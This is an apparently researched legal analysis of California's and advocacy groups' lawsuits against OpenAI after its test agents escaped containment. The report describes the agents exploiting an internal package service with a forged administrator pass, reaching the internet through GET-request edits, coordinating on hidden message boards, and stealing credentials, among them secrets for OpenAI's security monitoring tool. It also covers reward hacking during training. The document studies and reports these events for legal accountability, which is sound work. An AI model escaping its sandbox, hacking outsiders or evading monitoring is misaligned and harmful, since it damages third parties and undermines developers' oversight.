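California Attorney General Bonta did not need Hugging Face's permission to sue because the plaintiff is the People of the State of California, not the company. He is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, meaning a court-ordered end to a public nuisance. None of these would reimburse Hugging Face for its consultants or rebuilt machines.

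Advocacy groups sued OpenAI twice before Bonta did. Like him, they want a court to change how the company works, but they first have to show that they lost something themselves.

### Where the attorney general gets his power

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers sue in the name of the People, either "upon their own complaint" or after someone else complains to them (California Business and Professions Code, section 17204). Bonta therefore didn't have to wait for a complaint from Hugging Face. San Francisco's district attorney or city attorney could have brought a similar case.

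These officials can also ask for more than a private plaintiff can. Under section 17206, a court can impose civil penalties only in cases brought by public officials, and the money goes to public funds. Section 17203 lets a court make a company return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. That is the closest the UCL comes to compensating a victim. OpenAI has little to return, though, because the agents copied Hugging Face's data and code but are not known to have taken any money.

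Bonta's public nuisance claim rests on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets "any public body or officer authorized thereto by law" abate a public nuisance. The section doesn't name the attorney general, so he needs authority from elsewhere. California's constitution makes him the state's chief law officer and requires him to see that its laws are adequately enforced. In *Pierce v. Superior Court* (1934), a dispute over fraudulent voter registrations, the state's Supreme Court read that role to mean that he can bring any civil case he thinks necessary to enforce state law or protect public rights, unless the legislature has restricted him.

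Attorneys general have long used this power against businesses that some local people tolerated. In *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884), the state sued a gold mining company that washed away hillsides with jets of water and dumped the debris into a river. The company argued that miners had done this for years without objection. The court sided with the state, because a public nuisance does not become lawful when private people tolerate it.

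A victim can't sign away the state's claims either. In 2023 a California appeals court let the attorney general pursue Uber and Lyft over how they classified their drivers, even though the drivers had agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration. The state had not signed those agreements and was enforcing the law for the public. So even if Hugging Face had given up its right to sue in exchange for the full $100 million of computing power from OpenAI, Bonta could still have filed his case.

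This power is useful when an attack causes many small losses that nobody would sue over. It also gives one elected official a lot of discretion, and he may have political reasons for choosing one company over another. He can sue without showing that anyone in particular lost money, but he still has to prove that the company broke the law.

### Why private plaintiffs need a loss of their own

Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a UCL suit like Bonta's, except that they couldn't collect penalties. Justice Evans (2023) explains how that changed in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, a California Supreme Court decision. The old law let any person sue on behalf of "the general public", even if the business had never harmed them. Some lawyers were accused of using it to file frivolous cases against small businesses without an injured client. In response, voters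 passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Under the UCL, that means they must have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. Proposition 64 did not change public officials' power to sue.

Under section 3493 of the Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. Courts generally take this to mean a different kind of harm from everyone else's, not just more of the same harm. If a company blocks a public road, the driver with the longest delay usually can't sue for nuisance, but a driver whose car the barrier crushes can. Hugging Face would have a good argument that it suffered a special injury, because agents took over its servers. A business that changed its passwords as a precaution, along with thousands of others, would have a much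 weaker argument.

An advocacy group rarely buys anything from the company it wants to sue, so its only loss may be the time its staff spent on the problem. The Aetna case decided whether that loss is enough to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients to doctors outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought the policy interfered with medical judgment. It estimated that it diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to writing a guide for members, helping affected doctors deal with Aetna and asking state regulators to step in.

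Two lower courts ruled that the association had no standing. The appeals court thought this was the association's normal work, and worried that any group could get around Proposition 64 by helping its members and then calling the effort a loss. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that any real loss is enough, however small. Evans wrote that staff time is worth money even when staff are on fixed salaries, because the organisation loses the other work they would have done.

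The court required the organisation to have a genuine mission that predates the dispute and that the business practice threatens. The organisation must also have spent the resources responding to that threat. Resources spent on suing or preparing to sue do not count, because otherwise any group could hire a lawyer and claim the fees as its injury. The court let the association take its evidence to trial, without finally deciding whether it had standing or whether Aetna had done anything wrong.

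The appeals court's worry still partly applies, because a group considering a lawsuit can write a guide or hold a briefing first. But it has to have actually done that work, and a judge can ask for the records.

### LASST's suit over the July attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, almost seven weeks before Bonta did. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

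LASST argues that OpenAI broke section 502, California's computer crime law. That law lets the owner of a computer or its data sue, but LASST owned neither, so it sued under the UCL, which treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The complaint, as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), accuses OpenAI of taking data and of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing the agents to do so. LASST also claims more broadly that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It cites in support a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

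"Knowingly" is the difficult word, since OpenAI says it intended none of this. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means they strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The timeline partly supports this. By LASST's account, agents had first used the package service to reach the internet by 26 May and had taken administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI still resumed testing on 7 July. If staff understood by then that agents had been getting out, restarting the tests looks reckless, and LASST could argue that they chose not to look further. If staff only worked it out from logs afterwards, they were careless, which isn't enough for section 502.

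To establish standing, LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public on the attack, and that it has given three briefings. This is much less time than the doctors' association spent, but the amount shouldn't matter. LASST may find it harder to show that the hours were separate from the lawsuit. It is a legal organisation, and it sued ten weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, while the doctors' association waited about two years. Reading OpenAI's technical report closely would help with both a briefing and a complaint, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask for a breakdown of the hours.

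LASST will probably survive an early challenge on this point, because a judge ruling on a demurrer assumes the alleged facts are true. LASST will later need time sheets and testimony to prove the hours.

The group asks for an order that bars OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It also asks for its legal fees, but not for damages. Although the UCL doesn't provide for fees, another California law lets a judge award them to a private plaintiff who wins a significant benefit for the public.

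The order might achieve less than it seems to. OpenAI could say it would not have violated such an order in July, because it never knowingly sent the agents anywhere. An order that specified how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would be easier to enforce, though a judge would need a lot of technical help to write it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

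OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The company did not specify in its brief public statement whether it disputed California's standing, the hacking claim or both.

### The suit to stop new AI models

On 12 November four more nonprofits sued in the same court: Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also lists Whitmer of LASST and a lawyer from Gerstein Harrow, which worked with LASST on the September case, so the two suits share some people.

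The nonprofits use the July attack as their first example of a much wider problem. They cite other incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent police a false report and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and they note that Anthropic recently told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

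The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most intellectual work
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
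- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). That request goes much further than LASST's.

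The groups say that responding to the harms threatened by each company's models took resources away from other planned work. This is the Aetna theory again, but it's harder to apply here. LASST can point to one incident, one company and three briefings, while these plaintiffs have to connect the diverted resources to five companies, and some of that diversion may have come from worry about AI in general. A group set up to work on AI safety may also struggle to say what it would otherwise have been doing. That should be easier for Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes.

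The executives' warnings may support the argument that the technology is dangerous, but they don't help with standing, because a possible future catastrophe hasn't yet cost the plaintiffs any money. Nuisance raises a further difficulty, since the risk of human extinction is hard to call a special injury when everyone shares it. The groups have sued only under the UCL and use nuisance as an example of unlawful conduct. A judge would have to decide whether that lets them avoid section 3493.

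In an earlier case, a Hawaii resident who campaigned on AI safety asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The claims included public nuisance. In September 2025 the court found that the plaintiff lacked standing but allowed a rewritten nuisance claim, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Federal rules on standing differ from California's, so the ruling doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco. But the basic problem is similar, because the alleged harms fell on Hawaii as a whole.

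OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the November suit, and none of the defendants had filed an answer by the following day. If they challenge the groups' standing and win, the court may never decide whether their conduct was lawful. Bonta's case can't end over standing, so it is the most likely of the three to produce a ruling on what OpenAI did. The private suits still have some value as a backup, because a settlement by Bonta would not automatically end the groups' claims. If he settled for less than they wanted, they could normally continue their suits.

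### Could prosecutors bring criminal charges?

Delangue called the attack a crime, and prosecutors wouldn't need his agreement to charge anyone. The US Department of Justice enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. District attorneys in California can bring charges under section 502, and so can Bonta, who supervises them and can step in when he thinks they are not adequately enforcing the law.

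A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent, as Hugging Face would in a civil suit. Hugging Face would only have to show that intent was more likely than not, while a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, but no employee is known to have told the agents to break in.

California's new law against blaming the AI wouldn't fill the gap, because it applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", a term used in civil cases. Wilful blindness can sometimes substitute for knowledge in a criminal case too, but it normally requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Turning off safety filters to measure a model's full ability is weak evidence of that. Messages showing that managers had told staff not to investigate the earlier escapes would be much stronger evidence, but none have become public.

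Maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California. A prosecutor might be able to prove the offence without showing that anyone intended a hack, but the usual maximum fine is $1,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI.

A conviction for hacking could let Hugging Face recover its cleanup costs without suing, which Bonta's civil case cannot do. California courts must generally order a convicted defendant to repay the victim's economic losses, and the victim can be a company.

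Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement in July, but it is unclear whether this led to a criminal investigation, and prosecutors often keep such investigations secret. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Those demands are civil, and the commission can't bring criminal charges itself.

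A criminal investigation could also hinder Bonta's case. OpenAI as a company has no right to refuse to incriminate itself, but its employees do, so the engineers who know most about the July tests might stop answering his questions.

### What each party must show and can obtain

| Who acts | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own losses, and that OpenAI acted intentionally, knowingly or carelessly, depending on the claim | Damages and, for some claims, an injunction |
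| Advocacy groups | Under the UCL, an unlawful or unfair practice that cost them money or property, which can include diverted staff time; for a direct nuisance claim, a special injury | An injunction and possibly legal fees, but no damages under the UCL |
| Attorney general | A violation of the UCL or a public nuisance, with no need for a loss of his own or the victim's consent | An injunction, abatement, civil penalties and the return of anything OpenAI acquired unfairly |
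| Prosecutors | For hacking charges, intentional or knowing access without permission, beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, prison for any guilty individuals and repayment of Hugging Face's losses |

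## Why does California say the whole public was in danger?

Bonta sued for the public, so he has to explain why a break-in at one company endangered people who had never heard of it. He treats the July attack as one result of how OpenAI tests its models. In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta argues roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's models can find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without human help.
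2. OpenAI knew that the models behave unpredictably and may do destructive or deceptive things to finish a task.
3. It left out safeguards when it trained and tested them.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
5. Its agents attacked other organisations too.
6. So anyone who relies on a connected computer was exposed and had to bear the cost of protection.

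OpenAI's own reports support much of this. The last step, from a list of recorded incidents to a danger for everyone, is the hardest to support.

### What OpenAI knew about its models

The models' hacking ability is largely undisputed. In June and July, agents found at least two previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package service OpenAI ran inside its network. In June, they sent it a forged administrator's pass with an invalid signature, and the service sent back a valid pass.

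There is also good evidence that the agents behaved unpredictably. On 8 May an agent in training made the first attempt to trick the package service into reaching the internet on its behalf, while doing ordinary office work rather than a hacking test. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online but had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded with the same kind of trick.

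OpenAI's training may have made this worse. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly exploited parts of their environment when the intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for it, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task.

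OpenAI published these findings after the attack, so they don't establish what it knew beforehand. Bonta says the company was "well aware" of the problem and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He will need documents about particular models, such as an engineer's notes, which are stronger evidence than general warnings about the technology.

### The safeguards OpenAI removed

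Turning off the models' filters for a test was not careless in itself. Carmakers crash cars to learn how safe they are, but they do it on a closed site. At his press conference, Bonta made a similar comparison with cars and toys, and said companies should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

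Bonta's better argument is about the remaining protection. He writes that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the filing.

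OpenAI says its network controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. Some tasks needed web pages or software packages, so it could not cut off every agent. That explains why the package service existed, but not why the monitoring was so weak. OpenAI's later improvements also make it hard to argue that better monitoring was impractical.

### The warnings before July

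Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents were on the internet without permission. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation run.

Clearer signs came a month later, on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

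The service crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands, which meant agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly, but it repaired the service without addressing the models' tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This helps the company against an accusation that its leaders knowingly ignored the danger, but it also supports Bonta's accusation that oversight was poor. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

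OpenAI seems to have found other signs only when it reviewed its records afterwards. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed credentials and used one to set up a program on Hugging Face's platform that relayed web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

Two employees may also have warned top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The anonymous employees said no new security measures followed. Because the newspaper saw messages from the exchange, it is some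 of the best public evidence for Bonta's claim that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. Its value to him depends on whether the employees warned specifically about escapes or only about monitoring in general.

### Why Bonta rejects the "rogue AI" story

Bonta calls the attack foreseeable to draw attention to decisions people made. OpenAI's staff chose to run these models in this environment with little supervision, and to restart the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a shared service. Many people describe the agents as "rogue", which makes the attack sound like something the software did and nobody could have prevented. Bonta dismisses this as "science fiction fantasies".

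He writes that the models are unpredictable but the attack was predictable. Both can be true, just as a dog's owner may not know when or whom it will bite but still know that it needs a fence.

The more precisely one describes the attack, the less foreseeable it was. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate through folder names and get into Hugging Face by uploading a dataset. It was much easier to predict that agents would get out of the test environment, because they had done so before. A break-in at another company was harder to predict than an escape, but easier than the exact method. Agents had been misusing outsiders' accounts and services since May, but it is unclear how much of this OpenAI's staff knew by July.

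### RubyGems

Bonta says the July attack was one of a series. Outside researchers documented two of the earlier incidents in some detail.

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents also used RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to run code that collected already public information from UK local government websites.

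The agents also tried to use a previously unknown flaw in RubyGems to steal users' API keys, which work like passwords for software. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the agents succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months after the attack, according to Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026).

The researchers had only the uploaded packages to work from, hundreds of which had "oai" in their names. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. That is plausible, since the agents seem to have been looking things up on the web. But it doesn't help OpenAI much, because it means the agents attacked a public service without being given a hacking test.

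The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison points out that, if this is true, OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs months later or knew about it and kept quiet.

### DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation

DseWiki is a small German programming wiki run by volunteers. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits there in May and June. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts et al., 2026), the researchers' own account, gives a count of about 18,000 posts. The agents used several sites, which may explain the difference.

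These agents, too, had to look things up on the web. OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet, but they got around this with GET requests, which browsers normally use to load pages but which can also save edits on some sites. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and some impersonated its moderators. The known harm is mostly clutter, which the site's owner was deleting.

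Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably a different group of agents from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They also infer that OpenAI discovered the wiki message board and didn't tell anyone. If they are right, OpenAI missed another chance to act before July. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint also covers an incident at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Stanciuc links to earlier coverage of edits by the agents and an outage at Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. It is unclear whether the agents caused the outage.

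### Government data, employee records and OpenAI's own systems

California says agents took data from Australian government websites. Bonta writes that they attacked foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". In the nonprofits' separate lawsuit, Platkin LLP cites a BBC report about an Australian government healthcare database. It is unclear what data the agents took and whether it included sensitive records.

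California says agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses at some of the organisations OpenAI has notified. Criminals could use such details for identity fraud, but there is no public sign that anyone has misused them.

OpenAI's own network was also a target. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine underlying their test environment, then gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The same day, another model in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

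OpenAI disclosed all this itself and says customers' data was unaffected. The incident still matters to outsiders because agents that can interfere with the monitoring are harder to stop before they reach someone else. There is no public evidence that these agents turned the monitoring off.

### What does the figure of 80 cover?

Headwaters Wire notes that the count of incidents OpenAI gave Bonta's office appears as "over 80" in the complaint and "at least 80" in his press release. At his press conference, Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". What OpenAI counted as an incident matters far more than these small differences.

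The figure of 80 refers to losses of control, not to successful attacks on outsiders. In the complaint's introduction, California Attorney General Bonta doesn't say how many of these incidents stayed inside OpenAI's network. He mentions the attack on OpenAI's own systems just before he gives the figure, so it may well include incidents that never left the company.

The number of incidents also doesn't match the 100 outside organisations that OpenAI had notified by the end of September. One incident can affect several organisations, as the July attack did, and an incident inside OpenAI may affect no outsiders. It is also unclear whether the number includes failed attempts, such as the one to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

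OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym alone, so 80 incidents could be a tiny share of everything it ran. A low rate would make its tests look safer, but the danger to outsiders depends on the total number of escapes. A single incident can also involve hundreds of agents.

### From recorded incidents to power grids

Bonta argues that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. According to Barmann, who cites NPR, the complaint names power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions as possible targets. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and her 14 colleagues had made a similar argument in August, warning OpenAI of a possible "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm" to their citizens.

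No agent is known to have disrupted a power grid, an emergency service, a hospital or a bank. Such disruptions are predictions, which the recorded incidents only partly support. The agents went to Hugging Face because it might have material related to their test, and to RubyGems because it helped them fetch web pages. An agent would need a reason to attack a power company, such as a file or password it expected to find there.

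Accidental damage is easier to imagine. The agents crashed OpenAI's package service by using it heavily, and RubyGems had to turn away new users. The attempted key theft could have caused much wider harm. If an agent had used a stolen key to publish an altered version of a popular package, businesses that had never dealt with OpenAI could have installed it in their own software. Nobody has found that this happened, but an attack on one website is more likely to reach the wider public this way than through a direct attack on a power grid.

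Bonta can also point to harm that outsiders have already suffered. RubyGems' security team spent days on the attack, DseWiki's owner deleted messages, and each organisation that OpenAI notified had a reason to check its systems. Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm. It affected perhaps a hundred organisations, which is far short of the whole public, so he still relies heavily on the risk of future harm, which may or may not be legally enough by itself.

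### Was it just a badly designed test environment?

Some security engineers think people have put far too much emphasis on the AI in this story. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the attack a classic failure to separate systems, because every agent could reach one shared service with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, including those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, so they add further barriers and monitoring, which OpenAI did not do well enough.

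If Horatau is right, the attack was easy to foresee, which helps Bonta. But an ordinary mistake usually has a standard fix, and once OpenAI has applied it, the public may no longer be in much danger. OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It plans tighter network restrictions, regular automated security tests and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, though California notes that the company ended the pause on 1 October, six days after announcing it.

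Bonta blames OpenAI's culture and says the company kept going even when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. What happened in early July partly supports his claim, because OpenAI closed the known holes and agents found another within a day of the restart.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) also rejects what he thinks is OpenAI's view, that the problem is mostly ordinary. A better network can contain a model that has learned to exploit its surroundings, but it doesn't stop the model's attempts to exploit them. OpenAI's plan does include changes to training, but it is too early to know how well they work.

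### Does the limited damage undermine the argument?

The recorded harm is modest for such a dramatic incident, mainly exposed data and credentials, interrupted services and a lot of cleanup. No one appears to have been physically hurt, and agents may have moved on from a system once they had what they needed for a task.

Bonta replies that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". This is reasonable up to a point, because outsiders found the RubyGems and DseWiki incidents months after they happened. But the details he is still seeking could show that most of the other incidents were minor.

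A stronger reply is that OpenAI's controls deserve little of the credit for the limited damage, since the company didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face.

Going through 80 incidents without a disaster is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if every incident had the same independent 3.7% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 5% probability of getting through all 80 without one. So the record alone can't rule out a risk of that size, which would be alarming if incidents continued at this rate. This calculation is not an estimate of the danger, because the real incidents were neither independent nor alike, and many may have been trivial.

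### What if other developers have the same problem?

Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI uses this to argue that California has singled it out.

This argument works against OpenAI on the question of public danger, because people who use connected computers face more risk if several companies' agents escape. Bonta says that every company has a duty to develop these models safely, and that innovation must follow the law "no matter the product or the company".

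The comparison is a bigger problem for Bonta's explanation of the cause. If companies with different managers and policies had similar escapes, OpenAI's culture may matter less than how hard it is to contain capable agents. Bonta would then have to show that OpenAI's staff had clearer warnings than their competitors did.

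## What must California prove, and what could OpenAI pay?

Bonta has to prove that his claims are more likely true than not, the usual standard in civil cases. A judge will probably decide them without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's Supreme Court ruled that the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) gives no right to a jury, even when the government seeks penalties. Courts usually treat requests to abate a public nuisance the same way.

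California can win one claim and lose the other. The nuisance claim is about danger to the public and could lead to an expensive order to remove that danger. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) also covers what OpenAI told people about its safeguards. The civil penalties come from the UCL claim and could be a few hundred thousand dollars or, in theory, billions.

### How does a company answer for its agents?

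At his press conference, Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is suing over what OpenAI's staff did. They removed safeguards, ran the tests in a weak environment, monitored them badly and assured the public that everything was under control. He therefore doesn't have to treat the agents as people or employees to hold the company responsible.

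The hacking matters because it resulted from those decisions, so California doesn't have to prove what the model intended. Similarly, if a badly built dam bursts, the neighbours can sue the owner over how he built and inspected it.

California's nuisance law works in much the same way. The main question is whether the defendant created or helped create the hazard, and a company can do that with software as easily as with chemicals.

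The UCL also generally requires a defendant to have taken part in the practice. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a man sued Visa because merchants had mailed offers for foreign lotteries that carried Visa's logo. An appeals court ruled for Visa, which had not sent the offers and did not control the merchants. OpenAI is in a much weaker position than Visa was, because it trained the models, gave them their tasks and ran the network they escaped from.

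That reasoning may help the OpenAI Foundation, though. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the other defendant, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. Bonta has to show what each of them did. He could point to the Foundation's safety committee, but having the power to supervise the tests is not the same as taking part in them. Minutes showing that the committee had discussed the earlier escapes would help him a lot.

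### Does the public have a right to safe networks?

Under section 3479 of the Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything "injurious to health" and anything that obstructs the free use of property, so that it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public under section 3480 if it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time. Bonta used similar language in his announcement, saying OpenAI had threatened "the safety, health, and well-being of society" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

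OpenAI will probably reply that no public right was at stake, because Hugging Face's servers are private property. A burglar who breaks into 100 houses wrongs 100 owners, but he doesn't block a public road or poison a river. On this view, each organisation that the agents hacked has its own private claim, and adding those claims together doesn't create a public one.

Bonta's best answer is that people share some of these services as they share roads. RubyGems, a public library of code, stopped accepting new users for four days, which is closer to blocking a road than to burgling a house. Stealing one company's credentials is harder to compare to blocking a road, unless they give an intruder access to software that many others use.

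He can also rely on *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the most helpful California case for him. Ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint, which poisons children who swallow its dust or flakes. The companies argued that paint inside private homes could not interfere with a public right. The appeals court disagreed because the community as a whole has an interest in housing that doesn't poison children. A judge could decide that the community has a similar interest in safe computer networks.

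The comparison is limited because lead paint was in a huge number of homes and had a well-understood effect on health, while the agents reached perhaps a hundred organisations and no one is known to have been physically hurt. Some of the best-documented targets are also outside California, including the German programming wiki and the Australian government websites. Bonta would benefit from finding out how many affected organisations and users are in the state.

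### Was the interference substantial and unreasonable?

The test comes from *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), in which California's Supreme Court ruled that a court can stop conduct that isn't itself a crime if that conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with a public right. San Jose wanted to stop gang members from gathering in Rocksprings, a four-block neighbourhood where residents lived with drug dealing, gunfire and threats. The justices upheld the two disputed parts of the order, including a ban on members appearing in public together there.

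An interference is substantial if it causes significant harm, judged by how normal people in the community would react. It is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

Bonta will find it harder to prove that the interference was substantial. Residents of Rocksprings couldn't avoid noticing the gang, but most Californians would not have known about the July attack without news coverage. He can point to the cleanup work, the interrupted services and the exposed employee records. A judge may still think these problems were serious for the organisations involved but minor for everybody else.

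Whether OpenAI acted unreasonably depends on what the judge weighs. OpenAI has a strong argument if the judge weighs the value of hacking tests in general, since a developer has to know what a model can do before selling it. But Bonta objects to running the tests without adequate containment and monitoring, and OpenAI gained only speed, convenience and lower costs from running them that way.

OpenAI expects its new controls to need 20% more computing in some parts of training, which gives a rough estimate of what being more careful costs. That is a lot of money at OpenAI's scale, but it also shows that the company can afford these precautions and keep developing models.

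### Did OpenAI cause the harm, and did it have to know?

Bonta must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the nuisance, but not that it was the only cause. For example, Hugging Face's security weaknesses let the agents get further than they should have, but the agents would not have been in its systems at all if OpenAI had contained its tests.

Causation is usually much harder to prove when a company sells something legal that other people misuse. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. The court refused to extend public nuisance law to the manufacturing, marketing and sale of a legal product. It said Johnson & Johnson couldn't control the drugs after selling them, and worried that companies could face almost unlimited liability for social problems.

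The Oklahoma ruling doesn't bind a California judge, and much of its reasoning doesn't fit this case. Doctors, pharmacists and patients made decisions between Johnson & Johnson's marketing and an overdose, whereas no outsider did between OpenAI's tests and the break-in. OpenAI could also have stopped the agents by shutting down the test. The company can more plausibly use the court's broader arguments that nuisance law grew out of disputes over land and local disorder, and that legislators should write the rules for a new technology.

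The two sides may also disagree about how much California must prove OpenAI knew. In the lead paint case, the cities and counties had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they actually knew that this would create a hazard. Showing that the companies had sold the paint or failed to warn people wasn't enough. OpenAI could ask for the same standard. Bonta seems prepared for this, since he says the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product", as Lecher reports.

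Bonta could also argue that the knowledge rule applies only to companies that sell products. California courts have allowed nuisance claims over a defendant's own careless activities, and a test that got out of control fits that description better than a product sale. He already has good evidence of carelessness. But if he must also prove actual knowledge, much will depend on what staff understood when they restarted the tests on 7 July, and on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

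### Is the risk of another attack enough?

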